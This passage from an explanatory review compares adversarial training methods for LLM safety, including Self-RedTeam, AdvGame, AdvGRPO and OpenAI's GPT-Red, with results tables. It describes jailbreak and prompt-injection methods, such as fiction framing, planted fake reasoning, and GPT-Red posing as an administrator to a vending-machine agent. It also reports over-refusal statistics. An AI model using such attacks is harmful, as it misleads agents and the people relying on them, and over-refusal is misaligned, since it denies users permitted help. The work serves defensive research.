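The defender's responses to its training attacks became almost entirely harmless, but the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B still failed 37.2% of the time on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. This rate would be zero at the theorem's equilibrium, apart from errors by the judge.

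Liu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, and that exact equilibrium and zero harmfulness are hard to achieve in practice. The theorem also covers only the zero-sum rewards for harm and refusal. They propose treating the faithfulness and format rewards as soft versions of rules about which policies each side may use. If the penalties for breaking the rules are large enough, training should approximate a zero-sum game under those rules.

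They claim that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game, but the proof as written fails because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the rules forbid refusing benign prompts. A corrected proof could use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely. It would have to assume that such a defender is possible, though, and producing one is the purpose of the training.

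### How AdvGame differs

AdvGame also starts from harmful and benign seeds in WildJailbreak. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and a judge checks that they keep its meaning. The defender, a separate model, writes two responses to each faithful version. A larger language model then picks the better of the two responses.

The defender should comply when the seed is benign and deflect when it is harmful. Deflecting means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information, which Paulus and colleagues prefer to a flat refusal. For example, if a customer asks for a film's ending, the chatbot might describe the director's earlier work instead. Self-RedTeam's refusal reward could penalise the same reply if the judge did not count it as a refusal.

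The attacker has the opposite goals, so it wins when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. The judge chooses between the attacker's two prompts by comparing the defender's better response to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Both models then learn from the winning and losing texts with a loss like DPO's. Unlike in basic DPO, the training data is new at every step.

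Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent absolute scores. A judge model might give similar answers a 6 one time and an 8 the next, but still pick the better of two answers when given both.

They show that an idealised version of their game has exactly one equilibrium. For each prompt x, the equilibrium defender's policy has the form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(y) / β )

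Here π_ref is the original model, R is the defender's reward for response y, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the original model gives a safe and an unsafe response equally often, and the safe one's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.1, the value used in training, the safe response becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the unsafe one, which is then very rare but still possible. This idealised defender is also told whether the seed was harmful, which a real one has to infer from the disguised prompt.

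### The gibberish objection to zero-sum games

AdvGame avoids a zero-sum game mainly because the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish. If a judge scores each response to a harmful prompt from 0 to 10, separately for deflection and compliance, a zero-sum attacker earns minus the deflection score, while AdvGame's attacker earns the compliance score.

| Response | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker earns | AdvGame's attacker earns |
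|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| The harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the attacker scores as well when the defender outputs gibberish as when it gives the harmful answer. If strings that confuse the defender are easier to find than real jailbreaks, the attacker will learn to produce those strings, and the defender will get little practice against real jailbreaks. AdvGame is not zero-sum, because its attacker gains nothing by turning the defender's deflection into gibberish, even though the defender loses 9 points.

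The objection applies less directly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge labels harm and refusal instead of scoring quality. The judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. With rewards of size 1, gibberish earns the defender 0 on a harmful prompt, which is better for the attacker than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, it earns the defender the full 2, so the attacker has no reason to cause it. The game has a different weakness, however. Nothing in the game itself rewards a useful answer over a useless one, so Self-RedTeam relies on the KL penalty and the auxiliary fine-tuning to keep answers useful.

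*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), by contrast, argues for zero-sum rewards. Its method also uses one model for both roles, and a judge scores the harm in each response from 1 to 5. The attacker and defender receive complementary rewards, which are meant to prevent degenerate solutions in which both do well at once. AdvGame's rules leave some room for such solutions, since a vague answer with a few harmful details could score fairly well for both deflection and compliance. The two arguments concern different failures, and a designer could guard against both by rewarding the attacker only for clear violations.

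A strictly zero-sum game is harder to justify for prompt injection because the defender also has a task to finish. OpenAI's GPT-Red training, which Wallace and colleagues describe, rewards the attacker for a successful injection and the defender for resisting it and completing the original task. If the defender resists the injection but fails at the task, neither side succeeds. Wallace and colleagues call such rewards "typically asymmetric". The attacker also gets no reward for an invalid attack, such as one that changes text a real attacker could not reach.

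### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. The table gives attack success rates. PAIR and GCG optimise their attacks against the model being tested, while the other three tests use fixed prompts.

| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
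|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on most tests with readable prompts. The exception was DAN on Llama, where AdvGame barely improved on the original model. It had no clear advantage against GCG, whose suffixes look like random tokens, and Paulus and colleagues say they designed the method only for natural-language attacks.

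AdvGame preserved most of the models' usefulness. Qwen's score on the knowledge test MMLU stayed at 71.8%. In comparisons of answers, its win rate rose from 55.5% to 61.3% on Arena-Hard but fell from 29.9% to 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Llama gained on both comparisons and lost less than a point on MMLU. However, Llama's compliance with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to its attacker, which they consider too weak to write a wide enough range of these prompts for the defender to train on.

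The table also provides an outside check on Self-RedTeam, because Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen model its developers released, with GPT-4o as the judge on the fixed tests. On WildJailbreak, training reduced the attack success rate by 41%, close to the 43% reduction Liu and colleagues had measured. But the new test found no improvement on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. PAIR's success rate fell by 17%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Self-RedTeam therefore has a real benefit on some tests, but on others the benefit depends on how researchers measure it.

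### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the last shows the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
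| Judge scores each response separately | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| No averaging of weights | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 60.6% |

In the second row, the attacker learned only to write its prompts in the required format. Even so, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 69.6% for the original model. Training the attacker therefore helped, but most of the improvement came without it.

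Replacing comparisons with separate scores did more damage. Rewards on validation prompts rose while results on the safety tests got worse, which suggests the models had learned to exploit the judge. Full AdvGame generates its training text with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging (last row), the model failed on nearly half of the WildJailbreak prompts.

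These effects depend on the learning algorithm. In a version of AdvGame that used GRPO, generating text with averaged weights made the defender less safe, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. Paulus and colleagues found training with GRPO unstable but do not claim that it always is. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use GRPO, to train two separate models, and report that their defenders reach competitive safety while remaining useful. They update the models in alternation, as RARL does, and train the attacker alone beforehand so that the defender does not dominate it. They also normalise each kind of reward separately before combining them.

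### Is the comparison like for like?

Paulus and colleagues evaluated AdvGame and Self-RedTeam with the same prompts and judges, so their comparison of the finished models is fair. It does not isolate the effect of the game design, because the training differed in many other ways.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One for both roles | Two |
| Payoffs | Zero-sum, apart from the faithfulness and format rewards | Not zero-sum |
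| Judge during training | 7-billion-parameter classifier | Language model with 32 or 70 billion parameters |
| Feedback | Labels for each exchange | Comparisons between responses |
| Learning algorithm | REINFORCE++ | Variant of online DPO |
| Hardware | 4 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
| Length of a run | About 2 to 4 hours | Up to 48 hours |

At these limits, an AdvGame run could use 768 GPU-hours, compared with 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues also tuned AdvGame's settings extensively. For Llama, they trained the Self-RedTeam model themselves using its public code and may not have found the best settings for it.

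The GRPO version of AdvGame is a closer match to Self-RedTeam, since its judge also scores each response separately. On Qwen, attacks succeeded on 22.3% of WildJailbreak prompts against this version and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam, but the rates on HarmBench were closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%. On Llama, this version was much safer than Self-RedTeam but complied with only 45.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The two methods still differ in their payoffs, number of models, judge and computing budget, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

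AdvGame's results show that its full method works well on these models, but they are not evidence that zero-sum payoffs or shared weights caused Self-RedTeam's weaker results. None of the ablations makes AdvGame zero-sum, or makes its attacker and defender share weights, while leaving the rest unchanged. The ablations suggest that the judge and the way of generating training text could account for much of the gap.

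Latent adversarial training also produced low attack success rates, without joint training. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded on 5.8% of prompts against a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, compared with 6.4% for AdvGame's Llama 3.1. On DAN, the rate was 0% for the latent adversarial training model and 42% for AdvGame's. But AdvGame's model was much more useful, with a win rate of 41.0% on Arena-Hard compared with 20.7% for the other model.

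### Shared or separate weights

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model for both roles. A second model would roughly double the memory needed, which would prevent some researchers from using the method. They also argue that a model attacking itself can find and correct its own blind spots, whereas it might overfit to the patterns of an external attacker.

The Go experiments cast doubt on the second argument, because KataGo's self-play probably failed to expose a blind spot that both sides shared. A language model that doesn't recognise a certain request as harmful may likewise never use it as an attack. But here a separate judge labels every exchange, so the model can learn of a failure that neither role would have recognised.

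Paulus and colleagues object that shared weights mix two opposed objectives, so an update for one role can affect the other. For example, when Liu and colleagues sampled the attackers' outputs during training, 25.3% of Llama's were refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for three Qwen models. Llama's tendency to refuse harmful requests had carried over into the attacker role, which requires it to write them. The rate was 7.2% for an "abliterated" Llama, a version modified to remove most of this tendency. Even so, training the ordinary Llama made its defender safer on most tests.

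An attacker with its own weights can also refuse to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama did, so they used an abliterated version as AdvGame's attacker. Because their defender was a separate model, it kept its safety training.

If the attacker and defender share weights, developers can't release one without the other. A model might write a clever request for dangerous instructions but be unwilling to supply them, so Paulus and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Still, anyone who obtains a Self-RedTeam model could try giving it the attacker's instructions from training. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest telling the deployed model to refuse such instructions, monitoring its inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, and restricting who can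 download it. AdvGame uses separate weights, so its developers can deploy the defender and keep the attacker for testing.

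## Keeping the attacker strong and varied

In joint training, the defender practises only on the attacks its attacker produces. It learns little from a weak attacker because it wins too easily, and if the attacker keeps repeating one attack, the defender learns to resist mainly that attack.

### Why rewarding only success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker model earns 1 whenever the cinema's chatbot reveals a film's ending and 0 otherwise. Asking for a play works 60% of the time, asking for a quiz 50%, and asking for a translation 20%. At first the attacker uses these three approaches equally often, so it succeeds 43% of the time. Policy-gradient updates make approaches that do better than average more common, so the attacker asks for both plays and quizzes more often and translations less often.

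Once translations have nearly disappeared, an attacker that splits its attempts evenly between plays and quizzes succeeds 55% of the time. Quizzes still beat the chatbot half the time, but that is now below average, so the updates make them rarer too. The attacker earns the most by always asking for a play, because the reward includes nothing for variety. The chatbot then practices only against plays.

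A defender that keeps learning can change this. If the chatbot learns to resist most requests for plays, quizzes become the better choice, but the attacker can learn this only if it still tries quizzes. If one in 10,000 of its attacks is a quiz, a group of 16 attacks has a 0.16% chance of containing one.

A KL penalty preserves some of the original model's mix of approaches. If that model uses two approaches equally often and their success rates differ by ten percentage points, the better one ends up e^(0.1/β) times as common under the idealised formula for AdvGame's equilibrium. That is 2.7 times with β = 0.1, and about 485 million times with β = 0.005. Real training stops long before that ratio is reached, but a small β still does little to preserve the mix.

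### Training a stronger attacker

Variety is of little use if the attacks fail. When every attack in a group fails, the rewards hardly differ, so neither side learns much from that group.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-14B on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the target. With one message per attack, the ordinary model obtained harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests, a version trained to stop refusing obtained 22.5%, and a version trained to attack by reinforcement learning obtained 79.1%.

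The AdvGRPO method trains the attacker alone before joint training begins. Without this preparation, attacks on the finished defender succeeded on an average of 32.1% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 21.8% for the full method. These averages cover only three runs each, and the runs without preparation varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

They also trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against attackers of two sizes. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the defender answered harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

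| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender also refused more harmless prompts, so greater caution may explain part of the gain. Each trained defender comes from a single run.

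### AdvGRPO's attackers settle on fiction

AdvGRPO's attackers became less varied as they trained, even though they were rewarded for more than success. One score measures how fully the target's answer satisfies the harmful request. A second, with half the weight, measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, keeps to the request and follows the assigned strategy. An attacker can do well on both by reusing one framing, since neither score depends on how much a prompt differs from earlier ones. The attacker's KL weight was 0.1, so even the stronger penalty in the example did not prevent the narrowing.

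Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks for each test request. Almost every attack presented the request as material for a thriller or a crime novel.

Two remedies use entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The first adds a bonus to the training objective when entropy falls too low. It made the attacks slightly more varied but reduced their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, rescales the updates to keep entropy roughly constant. The success rate was almost unchanged at 83.8%, but the preference for fiction remained. Both remedies encourage varied wording, but an attacker can change its wording without changing its approach, for example by replacing "thriller" with "crime novel".

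Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore suggest four changes, which they did not test: rewarding the attacker for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, giving it several sets of instructions, adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training, and using a pool of defenders.

They suspect that narrow attacks explain why joint training helped less on DAN than on HarmBench. This is plausible, but the attackers in the diversity test had trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so the test did not measure how varied the jointly trained attackers were. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training each defender once the attacker's reward levelled off, because they reasoned that further training would mainly fit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

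### Self-RedTeam's attackers and a fixed defender

Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, produced more varied attacks than an attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a defender with frozen weights. They sampled about 250 attacks from late in each kind of training, using the same seeds, and had GPT-4o assign each to one of 35 published jailbreak tactics.

| Training | Most common tactic | Effective number of tactics |
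|---|---|---|
| Attacker against a fixed defender | 86.3% of attacks | 1.9 |
| Self-play | 29.8% of attacks | 4.6 |

The effective number of tactics is 2^H, where

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and p is each tactic's share of the attacks. Two equally common tactics give an effective number of 2, and a rare third one barely raises it. The attacker with a fixed target almost always embedded the request in a detailed narrative. The self-play attacker mostly divided its attacks between that tactic, playing down the request, and implying the harm without stating it.

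Co-evolution was not enough by itself to produce this variety, although Liu and colleagues credit it rather than any particular ingredient of the training. When they removed the private reasoning that precedes each move, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all the methods they compared, including training against a fixed defender.

Liu and colleagues also compared the attacker before and after self-play, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B with most of its refusals removed. A score for how dissimilar the attacks were rose slightly, from 0.832 before training to 0.866 after. The untrained model also predicted the new attacks much less accurately than its own, which they interpret as evidence of new strategies. That evidence is weaker, because a model usually predicts its own text well, and a change of style alone could make the new attacks harder to predict.

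### Tava's three runs

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that jointly trained attackers lost more than a third of their original variety. Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing reported for AdvGRPO by pairing a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a defender based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the KL weight was 0.005, the smaller value in the example above.

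In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier labelled which attacks succeeded, and the attacker was trained on the results with a GRPO-style update. This process was repeated once with new attacks. The defender then trained with DPO to prefer short refusals over the harmful answers it had given. Other training pairs favoured ordinary answers to harmless prompts, to prevent over-refusal.

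Tava measured variety on 26 other requests, with eight attacks on each. A sentence encoder converts each attack into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each request b, the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of attacks is d(b). Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances before and after training:

ADR = Σ d(b) after training / Σ d(b) before training

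An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last checkpoint, giving an ADR of 0.60.

Before training began, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced if the ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful. Tava checked this every four rounds on fresh samples. The success rate in the table is the share of requests for which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original defender.

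| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. The decline was uneven. In the first run, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. It later rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

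Those swings matter because Tava chose when to stop after looking at the results, and stopping at a favourable moment can make a fluctuating measure look more conclusive than it is. The budget was one reason for stopping, but the decision came after update 22 of 24, when the confidence intervals of all three runs were below 0.75, and before Tava drew the samples for the final check. One update later, the third run's interval was no longer wholly below 0.75. Tava therefore treats the intervals as descriptive. The experiment also left its reserved test requests unused.

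Longer attacks account for part of the decline. The attacks grew during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR after 12 rounds was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that all extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. A loss of around 30% is therefore a better estimate of the narrowing than the main figures, though this comparison was not part of the original plan.

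The attackers also came to favor requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, which made up 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. AdvGRPO's attackers likewise lost variety and settled on fiction.

### Why the findings on diversity differ

The two studies' main figures have different baselines. Liu and colleagues' figures of 29.8% and 86.3% compare self-play with training against a fixed defender, while Tava compares a trained attacker with an untrained one. Joint training could preserve more variety than training against a fixed defender and still lose much of the variety the attacker had before training.

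The baselines don't explain everything, because Self-RedTeam's attacks also became slightly more varied than those of its untrained attacker. Tava's attackers may have narrowed because their defenders never caught up. The attackers' typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so training put little pressure on them to change tactics. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. Self-RedTeam's attacker also reasoned before writing its attacks, a step that Tava does not describe.

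The choice of measure also matters. Liu and colleagues classified attacks on many different requests by tactic, whereas Tava measured the distance between several attacks on the same request. These measures diverged widely in Tava's third run, where ADR ended at 0.63 but the most common tactic accounted for only 32% of successful attacks in the last update, close to Self-RedTeam's 29.8%. An attacker can use several tactics and still phrase each one much the same way every time.

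Self-RedTeam is better evidence that a learning defender helps, because it includes an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Tava's experiment had no such comparison, so it can't show whether joint training caused the attacker's narrowing or reduced it. It does show that an attacker can finish joint training much narrower than it started.

### How GPT-Red constrains its attacks

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, applies attacker training on a much larger scale. It focuses on prompt injections against models that use tools. Most of its training tasks are ordinary ones, such as web research, coding or reading email, in which the attacker can alter one part of what the defender encounters.

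That part is a single tool response or a small set of unprotected files. If a user asks for a summary of their inbox, for example, the attacker might rewrite the body of one email. It can't change the user's request, the email tool itself or files that hold trusted instructions. A typical training episode has five steps:

1. The training system selects a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a harmful goal, such as sending out simulated private data.
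2. The attacker sees limited information, usually the user's latest message and the original text at the place of attack.
3. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender through a tool, and revises it. The tool sometimes returns everything the defender wrote, along with the probabilities of its tokens.
4. It submits one final attack, and programs and language models check that the attack is valid.
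5. The defender continues its task from the point of attack, and each side receives its own reward.

The trial attempts let the attacker learn about a particular defender. In a test with a frozen attacker, refining one attack over successive queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the number was large.

An attack that fails the validity checks receives zero reward. These checks may enforce a maximum length or require the text to match the format of a real tool response. In tasks where the attacker replaces an image, the new image must keep the information that the user needs. Without such rules, an attacker could succeed through changes that nobody outside the system could make, and the defender would train on situations that never occur in use.

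The separate rewards also keep the attacks relevant, because the attacker gets no reward for an attack that merely confuses the defender, even though the defender loses its reward.

Jailbreaks need different rules because the user is the attacker. A judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

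### The self-play experiments

Before the main run, Wallace and colleagues studied self-play on a smaller scale, using tasks from IH-Challenge, the dataset about conflicting instructions. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped when the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another.

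One experiment compared three ways to supply the defender with attacks: a frozen model wrote them from instructions, a frozen model refined them with the query tool, or an attacker learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, so the attacker was not cycling between strategies and forgetting the old ones.

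Wallace and colleagues report, without showing the data, that training only the attacker instead produced attackers that did well against their own target but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one style. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for a fixed defender.

Self-play with a single defender often narrowed the attacker's range of attacks too, so OpenAI trained the attacker against several defenders. Suppose one version of the cinema's chatbot is vulnerable to requests for plays and another to requests for quizzes. An attacker that always asks for a play fails against the second version. To do well against both, it has to keep both approaches and find out which one works on its current target.

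Wallace and colleagues tested this with nine frozen defenders. Attacks that had beaten one defender often failed when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Differences between targets can therefore encourage variety even when none of the targets is learning.

A pool has this effect only if no single attack works on all its members. GPT-Red discovered one class of attack that works reliably on a wide range of models. The attacker plants text that imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target then treats the planted conclusions as its own. Unless some defenders in the pool resist this class, the attacker gains little from using anything else.

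### The full GPT-Red run

The main run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions and using tools.

It is less clear how much the defenders learned during this run. The abstract describes a population of defenders training at the same time as GPT-Red, but the section on the final model describes a suite of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. If those models stayed frozen, the full run was closer to training an attacker against a varied but fixed pool than to the two-sided self-play of the smaller experiments.

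GPT-Red became a strong attacker. In scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and GPT-Red beat both. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

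OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent running a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

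The claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is based mainly on reading them. No measure like ADR is given for the full run, so nobody can say whether GPT-Red's scale and range of defenders prevented the loss of diversity that Tava measured.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training another model, GPT-5.6, with reinforcement learning. Unlike the self-play experiments, this production training added the attacks to a much larger mix of ordinary and safety tasks. It is closer to red-team-driven fine-tuning, with a trained model in place of the red team. OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in the same way since GPT-5.2.

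For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also withheld one dataset from each general type of task, and all of the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set. Even in the best result, about one attack in nine succeeded, though they had chosen many of the attacks for their strength.

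A second test repeated the scenarios of the 2025 competition, with GPT-Red attacking each model and refining its attacks as it went. Its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. That figure is an average over attempts, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can be higher. The test also left out the safeguards around a deployed model, which would make a real attack harder. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a newly trained attacker could succeed more often, just as new adversaries beat the Go programs that resisted familiar ones.

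The largest improvement came on direct prompt injections that imitate the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had learned to rank instructions by their source but had not trained against a strong automated attacker. However, the two models are several releases apart and differ in far more than this training. GPT-Red also generated the test attacks, so the result mostly concerns a class of attack that GPT-5.6's training data likely covered. To isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

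OpenAI produced all of these figures itself: it built the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests. One test used human-written attacks from the 2025 competition. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had resisted every one. The attacks were a fixed set, so their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, whose attacks then improve the next model. But a very robust defender can leave an attacker with little to learn from. If attacks succeed 4% of the time, a group of 16 independent attempts has a 52% chance of containing no successes. Including older, weaker models in the pool and letting the attacker refine its attempts would both help.

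GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages. Wallace and colleagues plan to cover these areas more fully. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore mainly concern prompt injection, whereas Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all deal with jailbreaks.

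## What adversarial training changes in a model's behaviour

Suppose the cinema's staff send fifty new attacks to their chatbot before and after adversarial training, and the number that succeed falls from twelve to two. The chatbot may have become better at recognising disguised requests for a film's ending. Or it may have learned to refuse more of everything, to open with a stock apology, or to write answers that the judge wrongly passes. The staff would need a different test to check each possibility.

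| Possible change | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of attacks | Harmful and harmless prompts written in the same style |
| General shift towards refusal | Harmless prompts, especially ones that look suspicious |
| A learned opening phrase | Supplying the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue |
| Adaptation to the judge | Scoring by people or by a judge that had no part in the training |

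### Recognition and caution

A simple example shows why attack success alone cannot separate the first two changes. In it, the chatbot gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts that resemble attacks and on 1 for real attacks. With the threshold at 1, half of the attacks succeed and the chatbot refuses 16% of the harmless prompts.

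Training could cut attack success to 16% in two ways. If it raises the average score of attacks to 2, the chatbot still refuses 16% of the harmless prompts. If it only lowers the refusal threshold to 0, the chatbot refuses half of them.

Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, seems to make the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the original Llama 3.1 8B 67.5% of the time, and the model answered 98.4% of harmless prompts written in a similar style. Self-play without private reasoning cut attack success to 2.4%, but the model then answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts. With the full method, which includes private reasoning and auxiliary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time and the model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts.

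The gap between the two average suspicion scores grew from 1.7 to 2.0 without private reasoning and to 2.3 with the full method. The threshold fell from 2.1 to 0.1 without private reasoning and to 1.5 with the full method. Both versions therefore recognised attacks somewhat better, but the version without private reasoning had the lower attack success rate mostly because it was more cautious. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the scores follow bell curves and treats every harmless response to an attack as a refusal.

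### Over-refusal depends on the kind of prompt

Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts instead have the structure of a jailbreak. Paulus and colleagues call refusing these two kinds of prompt lexical and structural over-refusal, respectively.

A model can improve on XSTest while getting worse on jailbreak-like prompts, so a study that uses only XSTest can miss the decline. AdvGame, which uses separate attacker and defender models, raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 84.4% to 88.0% but made it refuse many more jailbreak-like prompts. Self-play without private reasoning raised Llama's XSTest compliance from 92.4% to 98.5% but nearly halved its compliance on WildJailbreak.

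Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations, had the opposite effect in Liu and colleagues' tests. It cut XSTest compliance from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model still answered 82.4% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

The 0.4% figure needs caution because Liu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. They say that latent adversarial training is sensitive to choices such as which layers to attack, so a poor configuration could explain part of the collapse. Two other teams tested the model released by the method's developers, which is based on the older Llama 3 8B. Paulus and colleagues found that it answered 62.0% of the harmless XSTest questions. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, measured 52.8%, compared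 with 80.0% for the original model. Both teams also propose competing methods, but in both sets of results the released model refuses too many harmless questions while still answering more than half.

Self-RedTeam also did worse on AlpacaEval 2 when a rival team trained it. This benchmark uses a language model to compare answers with those of a strong reference model. Liu and colleagues report that their full method lowered Llama's win rate from 24.7% to 21.4%. Paulus and colleagues measured a fall from 29.9% to 13.1% for the copy they trained, but of only 1.3 points for the released Qwen2.5-7B model.

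### Conversation quality

Adversarial training has other drawbacks besides refusals. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for two models. "Harmless answered" is the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the model answered.

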